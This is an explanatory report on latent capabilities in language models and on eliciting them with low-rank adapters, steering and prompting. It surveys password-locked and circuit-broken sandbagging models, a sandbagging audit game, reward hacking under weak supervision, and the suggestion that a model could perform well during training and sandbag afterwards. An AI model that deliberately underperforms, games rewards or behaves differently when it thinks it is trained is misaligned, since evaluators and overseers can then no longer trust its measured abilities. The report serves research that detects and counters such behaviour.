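# Latent capabilities in language models and their elicitation with low-rank adapters

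## Latent capabilities and low-rank adapters: the basic ideas

A latent capability is an ability that a language model already has but does not show under ordinary prompting. A little extra training can sometimes bring it out. Engineers often do this with an adapter, a small set of new numbers that they add to the model without changing its original numbers, called weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used kind of adapter. When a model with an adapter succeeds at a task it used to fail, the adapter may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, and the success alone is not enough to tell which.

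*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one when judged by behaviour alone. Suppose that, before any fine-tuning, two models each solve 10% of a set of chemistry problems. One never learned the procedure the problems require. The other learned it from the text it trained on, but the prompt looks like a quiz, so it answers in a single line without working anything out.

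Eliciting a latent capability may take only a few examples and little computing power, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. Teaching a model a capability it lacks takes more of both, and Donoway and colleagues argue that the amount is easier to predict. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, states that a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has prompted correctly is a different hazard from a model without the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release, and a test at release would have missed those found later.

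### What counts as a capability

Whether a model can do a task depends on the conditions. Almost any large model could learn almost any task with unlimited training, and a strong model may fail an easy task if the prompt is badly worded. So "capability" here means the ability to do a task at a stated level of success, under stated conditions of prompting, sampling and training. For example, another laboratory can check the claim that a model solves 60% of a given set of problems with three worked examples in the prompt, one attempt at each problem and no further training.

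A capability is latent when the model's weights already contain the mechanisms for it but default prompting does not reveal it. Elicitation means getting a model to use a capability it already has. Teaching means training that adds knowledge or procedures the model lacked, which some papers call "capability creation". In a post about models trained to hide their abilities, Roger and Greenblatt define elicitation more loosely, as making an AI perform a task competently without a huge amount of additional training. Many practitioners use the word this way, though the definition does not specify how much training counts as huge.

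Training a model on a cipher with an arbitrary key is a clear case of teaching. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) includes such a cipher among its training tasks because nothing in a model's earlier training determines the key, so the model can only learn it from the new data. Even this task involves some elicitation, since the model can already apply a substitution table once it has one. Most real tasks probably mix teaching and elicitation.

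Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, demonstrated a latent capability in small image generators. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, which were not in the training set. For part of training, the models failed to produce small blue circles from the ordinary input, but the researchers could get them by altering the models' internal representations directly. The experiment shows that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompting can elicit it. Cognitive scientists have long made the same distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it on a given occasion. These were toy models of coloured shapes, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to language models is a hypothesis.

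### Why a capability may not show

Some capabilities are suppressed, meaning that another part of the model holds them back. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example from Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers added a steering vector to the model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as "bread". At one setting, the model reported the injection in 10.8% of trials. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model evidently already had the ability to detect injections before the removal.

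Other capabilities are untriggered, meaning that nothing suppresses them but the default prompt does not elicit them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a related test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept vector while the model processed an earlier turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, a difference too small to notice in a few hundred sampled answers. When they added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might have access to its own earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%, without any change to the model's weights.

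The same experiment suggests that cases don't always fit neatly into one category. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the model layer by layer and found a strong "yes" signal in the later layers that faded over the last two or three, so some suppression may also be involved. A trigger that works for one model may not work for another. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

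The remaining possibility is that the capability appears only in rare samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A correct solution might therefore come up once in a thousand attempts. A test with one attempt per problem will almost always record a failure, while a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Correct solutions may be rare because the capability is suppressed, or because the model assigns a higher probability to a worse way of answering.

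The word "gate" has two senses in this literature. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, "gate" features are parts of the model that push it towards a default answer of "no", and evidence of an injection makes them less active. Engineers also use "gate" for a control that turns something on. For instance, *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a "gated LoRA" in which a gate vector sets how strongly the adapter's update acts. From here on, "gate" means a part that blocks a behaviour, and "switch" means a control that turns something on.

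### Weights, fine-tuning and two ways to train

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying these lists by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that store what the model has learned. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length, and each number in the new list is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the original.

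Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new task produces a complete new copy of the model. Here, "base model" means the model before adapter training. Many papers use the term only for a model that has had just its initial, general training on text, which is more clearly called "pretrained-only".

Two kinds of training come up repeatedly in this report. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the example answers more probable given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

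This difference matters for elicitation because the example answers used in SFT can teach the model facts and methods it never had, while the scores used in RL carry very little information. As Roger and Greenblatt point out, RL can only raise or lower the probability of behaviour that the model has already sampled. A gain from RL therefore looks more like elicitation than a gain from SFT does, but it is not proof, because each round of training changes what the model samples in the next, and many small shifts can add up to a large change.

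### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task. Their method leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, it has d_out rows and d_in columns. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so BA can be added to W entry by entry. The inner dimension r is the rank, which is much smaller than both d_in and d_out.

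For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. The first term is what the base model's layer would compute from x. In the second term, A maps x to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a vector the length of the layer's output. When r = 1, A is a single row, and Ax is one number that measures how far x points in a certain direction. B is a single column, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to that number. A higher rank lets the adapter read from and write to more directions.

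Training goes as follows.

1. The engineer freezes W, so that training cannot change it.
2. A starts with random values and B starts with zeros. BA is then zero, and the adapted model begins as an exact duplicate of the base model. (If both started at zero, neither would receive a training signal and nothing would ever move.)
3. Training adjusts only A and B. In practice the software multiplies BA by a factor α/r, where α is a constant that the engineer picks, so that a change of rank does not require retuning everything else.
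4. Afterwards the engineer can add BA into W permanently, which costs no extra time when the model runs, or keep it separate and take it off again to get the base model back.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768, so training updates only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at rank 4 and on only some of its matrices. This shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

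An engineer has to choose the adapter's rank and which matrices to adapt. Rank often matters less than one would guess. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. Gröger and colleagues averaged results over 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Accuracy differed by only 0.003 between rank 1 and rank 64, while the adapter's gain over the base model was about 0.125.

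The choice of matrices seems to matter more. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how tokens draw on one another, and froze the feed-forward (MLP) matrices, which process each token separately. Later practice has been to adapt the MLP matrices too. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that attention-only adapters do worse even when a higher rank gives them the same number of trainable parameters. It reports the best results from adapting every weight matrix, with the MLP matrices mattering most. It also found that LoRA at small ranks matches full fine-tuning in RL, which fits the idea that scores carry little information.

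Low-rank adapters are small only relative to the model. Gröger and colleagues' rank-8 adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters has 9.2 million parameters, around 0.6% of the total. That is plenty of room for new facts, so the size of an ordinary LoRA does not show that the model already had the ability. Much smaller adapters, some with a single fixed vector per layer, are a harder test of whether it did.

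### Why researchers expected small updates to work

The idea behind LoRA came from work on what researchers call intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a few thousand examples are enough to tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They wrote the tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

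where θ₀ stands for the original weights, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that turns those d numbers into a change to all the weights. One can think of d sliders, each of which moves the entire model in its own random pattern. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that still gives a satisfactory result, which they took to be 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

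For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, about 200 sliders, or less than a kilobyte of numbers, were enough to recognise paraphrases, and about 800 were enough to match duplicate questions. Larger models tended to need fewer. When the researchers trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the number of sliders needed kept falling as pretraining went on, although the model was not pretrained on these tasks. They interpreted this to mean that pretraining builds a framework in which a new task can be described very briefly.

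The 90% should be read with some caution because it is a share of the score, not of the improvement. Suppose guessing gets 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task and full fine-tuning gets 85%. The threshold is then 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the possible gain. Hu and colleagues also went beyond the earlier result when they assumed that the change to each weight matrix would have low rank, since a handful of random sliders can produce a change of very high rank. The earlier result suggested low rank as a hypothesis, and the support for it came from the method working in practice.

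### Measuring how much an adapter recovers

To compare adapters across tasks, researchers need a common scale. A popular one comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. They hoped that the weak labels would elicit what the strong model already had, with no need to teach it anything, and the strong models did come out better than their teachers. With a model at the level of GPT-2 supplying the labels for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. They called this fraction the performance gap recovered. In work on adapters the base model takes the place of the weak teacher:

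performance gap recovered = (adapter's score − base score) / (full fine-tuning score − base score)

A value of 0 means the adapter achieved nothing, and 1 means it did as well as training all the weights.

The base score appears twice in this formula, and it depends on the prompt. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined seven widely shared RL papers and argued that most had scored their untrained models too low, through poor answer formats, faulty parsing or unsuitable sampling settings. One paper gave a Qwen mathematics model 49% on a set of 500 problems where several others had measured about 64%. If an adapter took this model to 70% and full fine-tuning took it to 80%, the adapter would have recovered 68% of the gap using the 49% base score, but only 38% using 64%. A commenter objected that a better test set-up might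 have raised the trained models' scores too, which could not be checked because those models had apparently not been released. The papers' conclusions are therefore more unproven than refuted, but the share of the gap recovered still depends on measuring the base score correctly.

The problem is most serious when elicitation starts from a pretrained-only model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the gap between such a model and full fine-tuning. Because the model has not been trained to follow instructions, part of its early gain may come from learning what an answer should look like. Donoway and colleagues treat this format learning as separate from acquiring a capability.

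The top of the scale can also be unreliable, because the full fine-tuning score depends on how well the training was run and may be lower than the best the model can do. In the experiments of Gröger and colleagues, the base models averaged 0.620, full fine-tuning 0.718 and rank-8 LoRA 0.745, so by the formula LoRA recovered about 128% of the gap.

Even when both ends of the scale are measured well, a high figure is as consistent with teaching the model a new ability as with eliciting one it already had. Telling the two apart requires independent evidence of what the base model had. Some researchers hide an ability themselves, as in password-locked models, which show it only when the prompt contains a password. Others look for abilities that ordinary models have but don't show, even though nobody hid them deliberately, or try to delete knowledge from a model and then test whether training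 recovers it. Researchers can also shrink the adapter until it has hardly any room to store a new skill, count the bits of information that training adds, or inspect a trained adapter to see which parts of the model it acts on. They can also sample the base model repeatedly, without any training, to check whether its outputs already include the right answers.

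## Models trained to hide a capability

Researchers can be most certain that a model has an ability it does not show if they hid the ability themselves. They take a model that can do a task and train it to do the task badly unless some condition holds, such as a password in the prompt. Other people then try to restore the ability without the password. If they fail, the researchers can confirm that the ability was there by entering the password.

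Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Most of them stand in for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They also supply a good yardstick for elicitation. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score a method by

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

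On this scale, 100% is a level of performance the model demonstrably reaches, whereas for the performance gap recovered, 100% is set by a separate training run. A recovery well above 100% means that training produced something the lock had not been hiding.

### How a password lock is built

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model on a mixture of prompts containing the password, paired with good answers, and prompts without it, paired with answers from a much weaker model. Without the password, a password-locked model therefore makes a real but poor attempt at the task, as a less able model would.

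The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. Without wrong passwords in the training data, a model could learn to do well whenever the prompt contained any out-of-place sentence, so 80% of the weak examples included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby." or a chess opening.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak ones mostly had 1 billion. On most tasks the researchers first fine-tuned the strong model to give it as much ability to hide as possible. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise the weak model often made no meaningful attempt. The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test.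 The researchers used separate sets of problems for locking, elicitation and final scoring, so a model could not do well by remembering answers from its training.

Better performance after the password is evidence of a hidden capability only if the password itself doesn't help with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary. A password that is just a remark about reading carefully contains no mathematics, so a model that solves far more math problems after reading it must already have had the ability to solve them.

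### What it takes to unlock one

Tasks with long answers needed very little training. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked program could hardly teach a model to write thousands of others, which is the best reason to think the training elicited a skill the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a full written answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

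The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. Even correct demonstrations could fall short. On the task of explaining faulty code, training on reference explanations never reached the password score, while training on the strong model's explanations did. The locked model probably could not imitate the reference explanations well, so someone without the password might have attributed its lower score to a lack of ability.

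Unlocking also spread beyond the problems in the training set. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics or one level of difficulty fully unlocked the others. When the researchers locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training on one helped unlock the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent, but it occurred even when each subject had its own password. The researchers interpret this to mean that "give the right answer" remains a more salient idea to the model than "give the right answer in biology".

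Elicitation was less reliable without good answers to copy. Greenblatt and colleagues used RL, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One version, expert iteration, ran for 50 rounds, each of which sampled 640 answers and fine-tuned the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics when the lock imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which solves so few of the problems that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce. RL also failed, as one would expect, when the lock made the model emit random tokens. A short round of supervised training on middling answers before RL helped a lot.

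In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) pursued that combination. They trained a model to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore its performance using only supervisors weaker than the model. RL alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well with the supervisor without really improving. Supervised training alone was enough with a moderately weaker supervisor but not with a much weaker one. Supervised training followed by RL worked in both cases. The technology site The Decoder reports in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* that the model recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance, even when the supervisor was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Supervised training seems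 to make the model stop routinely answering wrongly, so that it then tries enough correct answers for RL to reinforce.

A gain from RL is stronger evidence of elicitation than a gain from supervised training. But RL is also the method most likely to miss a hidden ability, because it works only if the model first produces some correct answers by chance.

### Circuit-broken models and The Elicitation Game

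In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made an ordinary password lock harder to break by adding a technique called circuit breaking. Tan and colleagues, who built their own version, describe two stages of training. The first creates a password lock like those above. The second trains several middle layers to shift the hidden state away from its earlier value when the prompt lacks the password. These changes compound from layer to layer, so correcting the state at one point does not undo the rest.

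The game compared three ways to restore the ability: prompting, steering with an added vector, and fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, but steering could not. Only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

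A later test by Le and colleagues suggests why code is harder. They applied a more precise form of steering to the multiple-choice circuit-broken models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Most of the hidden performance seemed to come back when judged by the answer letter alone. But when the models wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was only about a third. A multiple-choice test needs only one good token, while a program needs hundreds in a row, and without the password the circuit breaking interferes with every one of them. Fine-tuning probably works better here because it can change the weights that cause the interference.

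The negative finding on steering holds up less well for plain password locks. Le and colleagues studied the direction in the hidden state that separates locked from unlocked behaviour. In one small Qwen model, the position along this direction was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the position had moved about 60% of the way to its unlocked value, then jumped. Ordinary steering adds a set amount and may stop short of that threshold. Le and colleagues instead set the position to its unlocked value in a few well-chosen layers. Across eleven models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. On code, it recovered over 90% in three models specialised for programming, but only 39% in a general one. Le and colleagues tested only plain password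 locks that they had made themselves, so the result narrows the earlier finding on code without overturning it. The method also requires a sample of the model behaving honestly, which they obtained by using the password.

Fine-tuning has also failed to recover hidden abilities. When Le and colleagues rebuilt the circuit-broken lock, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The ability was still there, since the model's accuracy with the password was within 0.04 of the original's, and removing the adapter that did the circuit breaking restored the ordinary password lock. Tan and colleagues later restored the full ability in circuit-broken models without changing any weights. They stored the internal data that the model computes from the password and that later tokens attend to, then inserted it into runs whose prompts had no password. An evaluator with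 only the fine-tuning result would have wrongly concluded that these models had little hidden ability.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting with five solved examples on the password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, using demonstrations from MMLU. On the password-locked models, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, but both did much worse than prompting, and their results varied widely between runs. On the circuit-broken models, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally, and both did better than prompting. The weak fine-tuning results on the password-locked models are consistent with the earlier finding that multiple-choice tasks need many demonstrations.

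The same study also tried a much smaller adapter, which trains a few numbers for each selected attention head. Attention heads are the parallel units within a layer that let tokens use information from one another. The researchers picked heads that lost many of their usual links with other heads when the model underperformed. On the password-locked models, this adapter roughly matched the five-example prompt, and its results varied far less than LoRA's. LoRA had many more parameters, so it was presumably not limited by capacity. With few demonstrations, the choice of where to intervene seems to have mattered more than the adapter's size.

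### The sandbagging audit

All these tests begin with a model that somebody knows is locked, but an outside evaluator would not know this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a contest to test how well an evaluator would do. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team tried to tell which ones were.

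Both sandbaggers started out as Llama-3.3-70B. The first, named Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on a wide range of tasks unless it received its password. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles that require software tools. Its "password" was a two-space indentation in the description of the tools, and it did badly with the usual four spaces. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using many double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

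In the first phase, the blue team could prompt the models and inspect their internal states but could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it could also train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned the suspect model for many passes on one correct solution from a stronger model, then kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. This showed that Cedar had been underperforming, as its scores rose by a large amount that roughly matched the size of its underperformance. The team still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers ran that training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

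Training on one demonstration restored performance in both sandbaggers, but it was less clear evidence of what they had been hiding. The right password raises Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, while training raised it by more than two and a half times as much. Cedar, too, always finished above its password score. The excess could come from ordinary elicitation that the password does not trigger, repair of damage from the lock training, or something the demonstration taught. Keeping the best of many passes also inflates the figure, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

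Models that had not been trained to hide anything also improved. One of the honest models gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, the blue team's trusted comparison model, gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. The demonstration may have drawn out an ability the models already had, or they may have learned something from it. The gains alone do not show which.

The answer is clearer for noughts and crosses, where most of the models, honest or not, reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. The demonstration taught them a winning sequence of moves, which they could repeat in every game because their opponent always made the same replies. A small training set is therefore good evidence of elicitation only when the test requires more than the example contains.

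Taylor and colleagues also trained models on one task and tested them on another, which should make it less likely that the training directly taught the tested skill. After a single science demonstration, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points on noughts and crosses, where it reached 100%. Science questions don't teach a model how to win at noughts and crosses, so these gains look much more like elicitation. But transfer did not distinguish the sandbagging models from the others. The trusted Llama model gained as much on the reasoning tasks from a programming example as from an example of one of those tasks. Oak showed almost no transfer, because its lock covered only one kind of task and training on the others had nothing to unlock.

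The audit involved ten models, including those in a practice round, and only one blue team, so its results cannot establish how often such methods would succeed in general. They do show that removing underperformance can be easier than proving it was there. This affects what evaluators can conclude from a performance gain.

### Whether planted locks are too shallow

Experiments on models deliberately trained to hide an ability may overstate how well elicitation works. A model builds up its abilities over a long pretraining run, but it usually learns to hide one during brief fine-tuning at the end. Earlier studies found that such fine-tuning tends to make superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If that is what happens here, one demonstration recovers the hidden ability because the fine-tuning changed the model only superficially, and an ability that ordinary training has unintentionally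 suppressed could be much harder to elicit.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that the locks are weak. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which the lock was supposed to produce anyway, and correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, but they found a reliable fix only for MMLU. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* also reports difficulty training sandbagging models that could withstand even weak countermeasures. The locks also appear to be simple internally. Tan and colleagues installed them by prompting, fine-tuning and RL in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 28 of 33 runs, resetting the hidden state along one direction in one layer was enough to restore the ability.

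Greenblatt and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested models that were locked from the start of training. These models had only 18 million parameters, and their task was to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned all the functions before being locked through fine-tuning, but the total was still small. The odd gain from weak answers did not appear in the models locked from the start, though the researchers describe this finding as preliminary.

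This reasonably answers the worry about fine-tuning, as far as an 18-million-parameter model can. It is weaker evidence about natural suppression, because a model locked from scratch still has a single, clear-cut switch. The researchers also tried a less artificial switch in a larger model, which they trained to do mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it. The researchers acknowledge, however, that capabilities may be hidden for other reasons and depend on context in much more complicated ways.

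Greenblatt and colleagues also note that a password-locked model was recently trained on the hidden task, often to a higher standard than before, and learned to give good answers in a suitable format. An ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining may be much less ready for use. They therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. In this report's terms, password locks are a better model of suppressed capabilities than of untriggered ones.

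A method that recovers capabilities researchers have hidden in one way may fail on those hidden in another. Adding random noise to the weights roughly doubled the scores of models that Taylor and colleagues had simply told to underperform, but raised those of Cedar and Oak by only about 9% on average. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and RL each suppress an ability along a different direction in the hidden state. A correction fitted to a model prompted to hide an ability recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to do so. When they used RL to spread the suppression over a whole written answer, their method failed in three runs out of four. Because suppression differs this much even within one laboratory's experiments, there is little reason to expect natural suppression to resemble any one of these kinds.

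Unlike a model with a simple password lock, a real sandbagging model might also respond to the elicitation attempt. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such a model might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training, so that training had nothing to correct, and underperform elsewhere. Ryd and colleagues found that models that could tell training from deployment could do well throughout training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

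## Capabilities found suppressed without anyone hiding them

Experiments with planted locks don't show whether suppression that arises in ordinary training is similar. The best-documented natural case involves models' ability to report that someone has added a concept to their internal activity. Nobody trained the models to hide this ability, but they show only part of it under default prompting.

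### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026) introduced the test at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher first makes a steering vector for a word such as "bread" by taking the model's hidden state on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average hidden state on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The model then reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and is asked whether it detects one and what it is about. In injection trials, the researcher adds the vector to the hidden state at one layer while the model answers; control trials omit this step.

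The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought. The false positive rate is the share of control trials in which it reports one. The two rates need to be read together, since a model that always said yes would score 100% on both. Detection is more interesting than naming the concept, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, but has no obvious connection with the word "yes".

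In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and made no false reports in 100 control trials. Some failures suggest that the models had the information but did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a larger test on Gemma3-27B, with 500 concepts and 100 injection trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, with no false positives. The model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic in every trial, but never detected 63 others, including silk. The absence of false positives also depends on the trial number given in the prompt. The researchers used the numbers 1 to 10 and found that some others caused false reports.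 For example, "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

### Evidence carriers and gates

The same researchers traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. They used transcoders, a tool that rewrites the computation in a layer's MLP as many separate features, each responding to something fairly specific. They found two groups of features that matter, one acting after the other.

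The first group, called evidence carriers, sits mostly in the layers just after the injection. A carrier becomes more active the further the hidden state moves in a particular direction. Some carriers respond to a specific subject. For example, one responds to geological terms and becomes active when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and transitions in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little.

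The second group, the gates, is in later layers. In ordinary text, the gates respond to the words leading up to a "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, they push the answer towards "no" and are most active when there is no injection. During an injection, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no" so that the model can answer "yes".

To check that the gates cause the answer, the researchers left the injection in place but set the top 200 gates back to their activity in control trials. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into runs with no injection, the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" made no measurable difference, so the model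 seems to say "yes" largely because the gates are no longer pushing it towards "no".

This fits the definition of a suppressed capability, but the gates that suppress correct reports also appear to suppress false ones. A model that didn't answer "no" by default would be a poor detector, so the gates are also part of the ability they suppress.

### What one trained vector recovered

If the default "no" is too strong, a small push against it might be enough. The researchers trained a single bias vector, the simplest form of shift adapter, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one layer's MLP whatever the input. The training set had 8,000 examples built from 400 concepts, half of them with an injection. The target was a sentence naming the concept when there was an injection and a denial when there wasn't.

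On 100 concepts outside the training set, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 54.7 points. The false positive rate stayed at zero. Weakening the model's refusal behaviour had also raised detection, but with some false positives.

Testing on held-out concepts checks that training did not just teach the model to recognise 400 particular vectors. False positives matter because the easiest way to raise detection is to make the model answer "yes" more often, and the trained vector does generally push the model towards "yes". If that were its only effect, false positives would have risen too.

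Another reason to call this elicitation is that the bias vector is identical in injection and control trials, so it holds no information about which kind of trial is running. The rest of the network has to distinguish them, using weights that the training did not change. The vector also improved detection when the injection came in a later layer than the vector, and the layers where injections were easiest to detect stayed much the same. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly amplifies existing components.

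The vector brought out a narrow capability. The researchers also tested whether the model could distinguish its own earlier answers from ones that someone else had inserted into the conversation. With the vector, it identified 16.1% of the inserted answers, down from 36.3% without it. It also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer to an exam question, and its responses were about half as long. Its detection of factual errors in text hardly changed. The vector seems to make the model answer more briskly and assertively, which helps with injected concepts but harms some other kinds of self-report.

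A larger adapter gives a more ambiguous result. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained rank-32 LoRAs on seven models to detect and name injected concepts. In Qwen 2.5 32B, detection on held-out concepts rose from 7.9% to 95.5% with no false positives. But when they tested the adapted Gemma 2 9B on vectors made by other methods, it detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the kind used in training, and almost none of the others. This suggests that the training built a detector for one family of vectors.

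Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that the training redirected an existing computation, because the unadapted model already transforms injected vectors in a similar, predictable way. This shows that the adapter could build on an existing transformation, but not that the unadapted model had a detector, since a rank-32 LoRA has ample capacity to add one.

### What the model is detecting

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a less reassuring result. They kept the usual introduction about injected thoughts but ended with the question "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" The model always answered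 "no" without an injection, but said "yes" in as many as 12% to 16% of cases with one. It was still more likely to report an injected thought than to claim an impossible bodily experience, such as having hands.

A bias of this kind probably explains some of the detections in open models, but not all of the Gemma results. If "yes" came from movement in a single direction, a vector and its exact opposite could not both produce it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts and, separately, its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both versions triggered detection.

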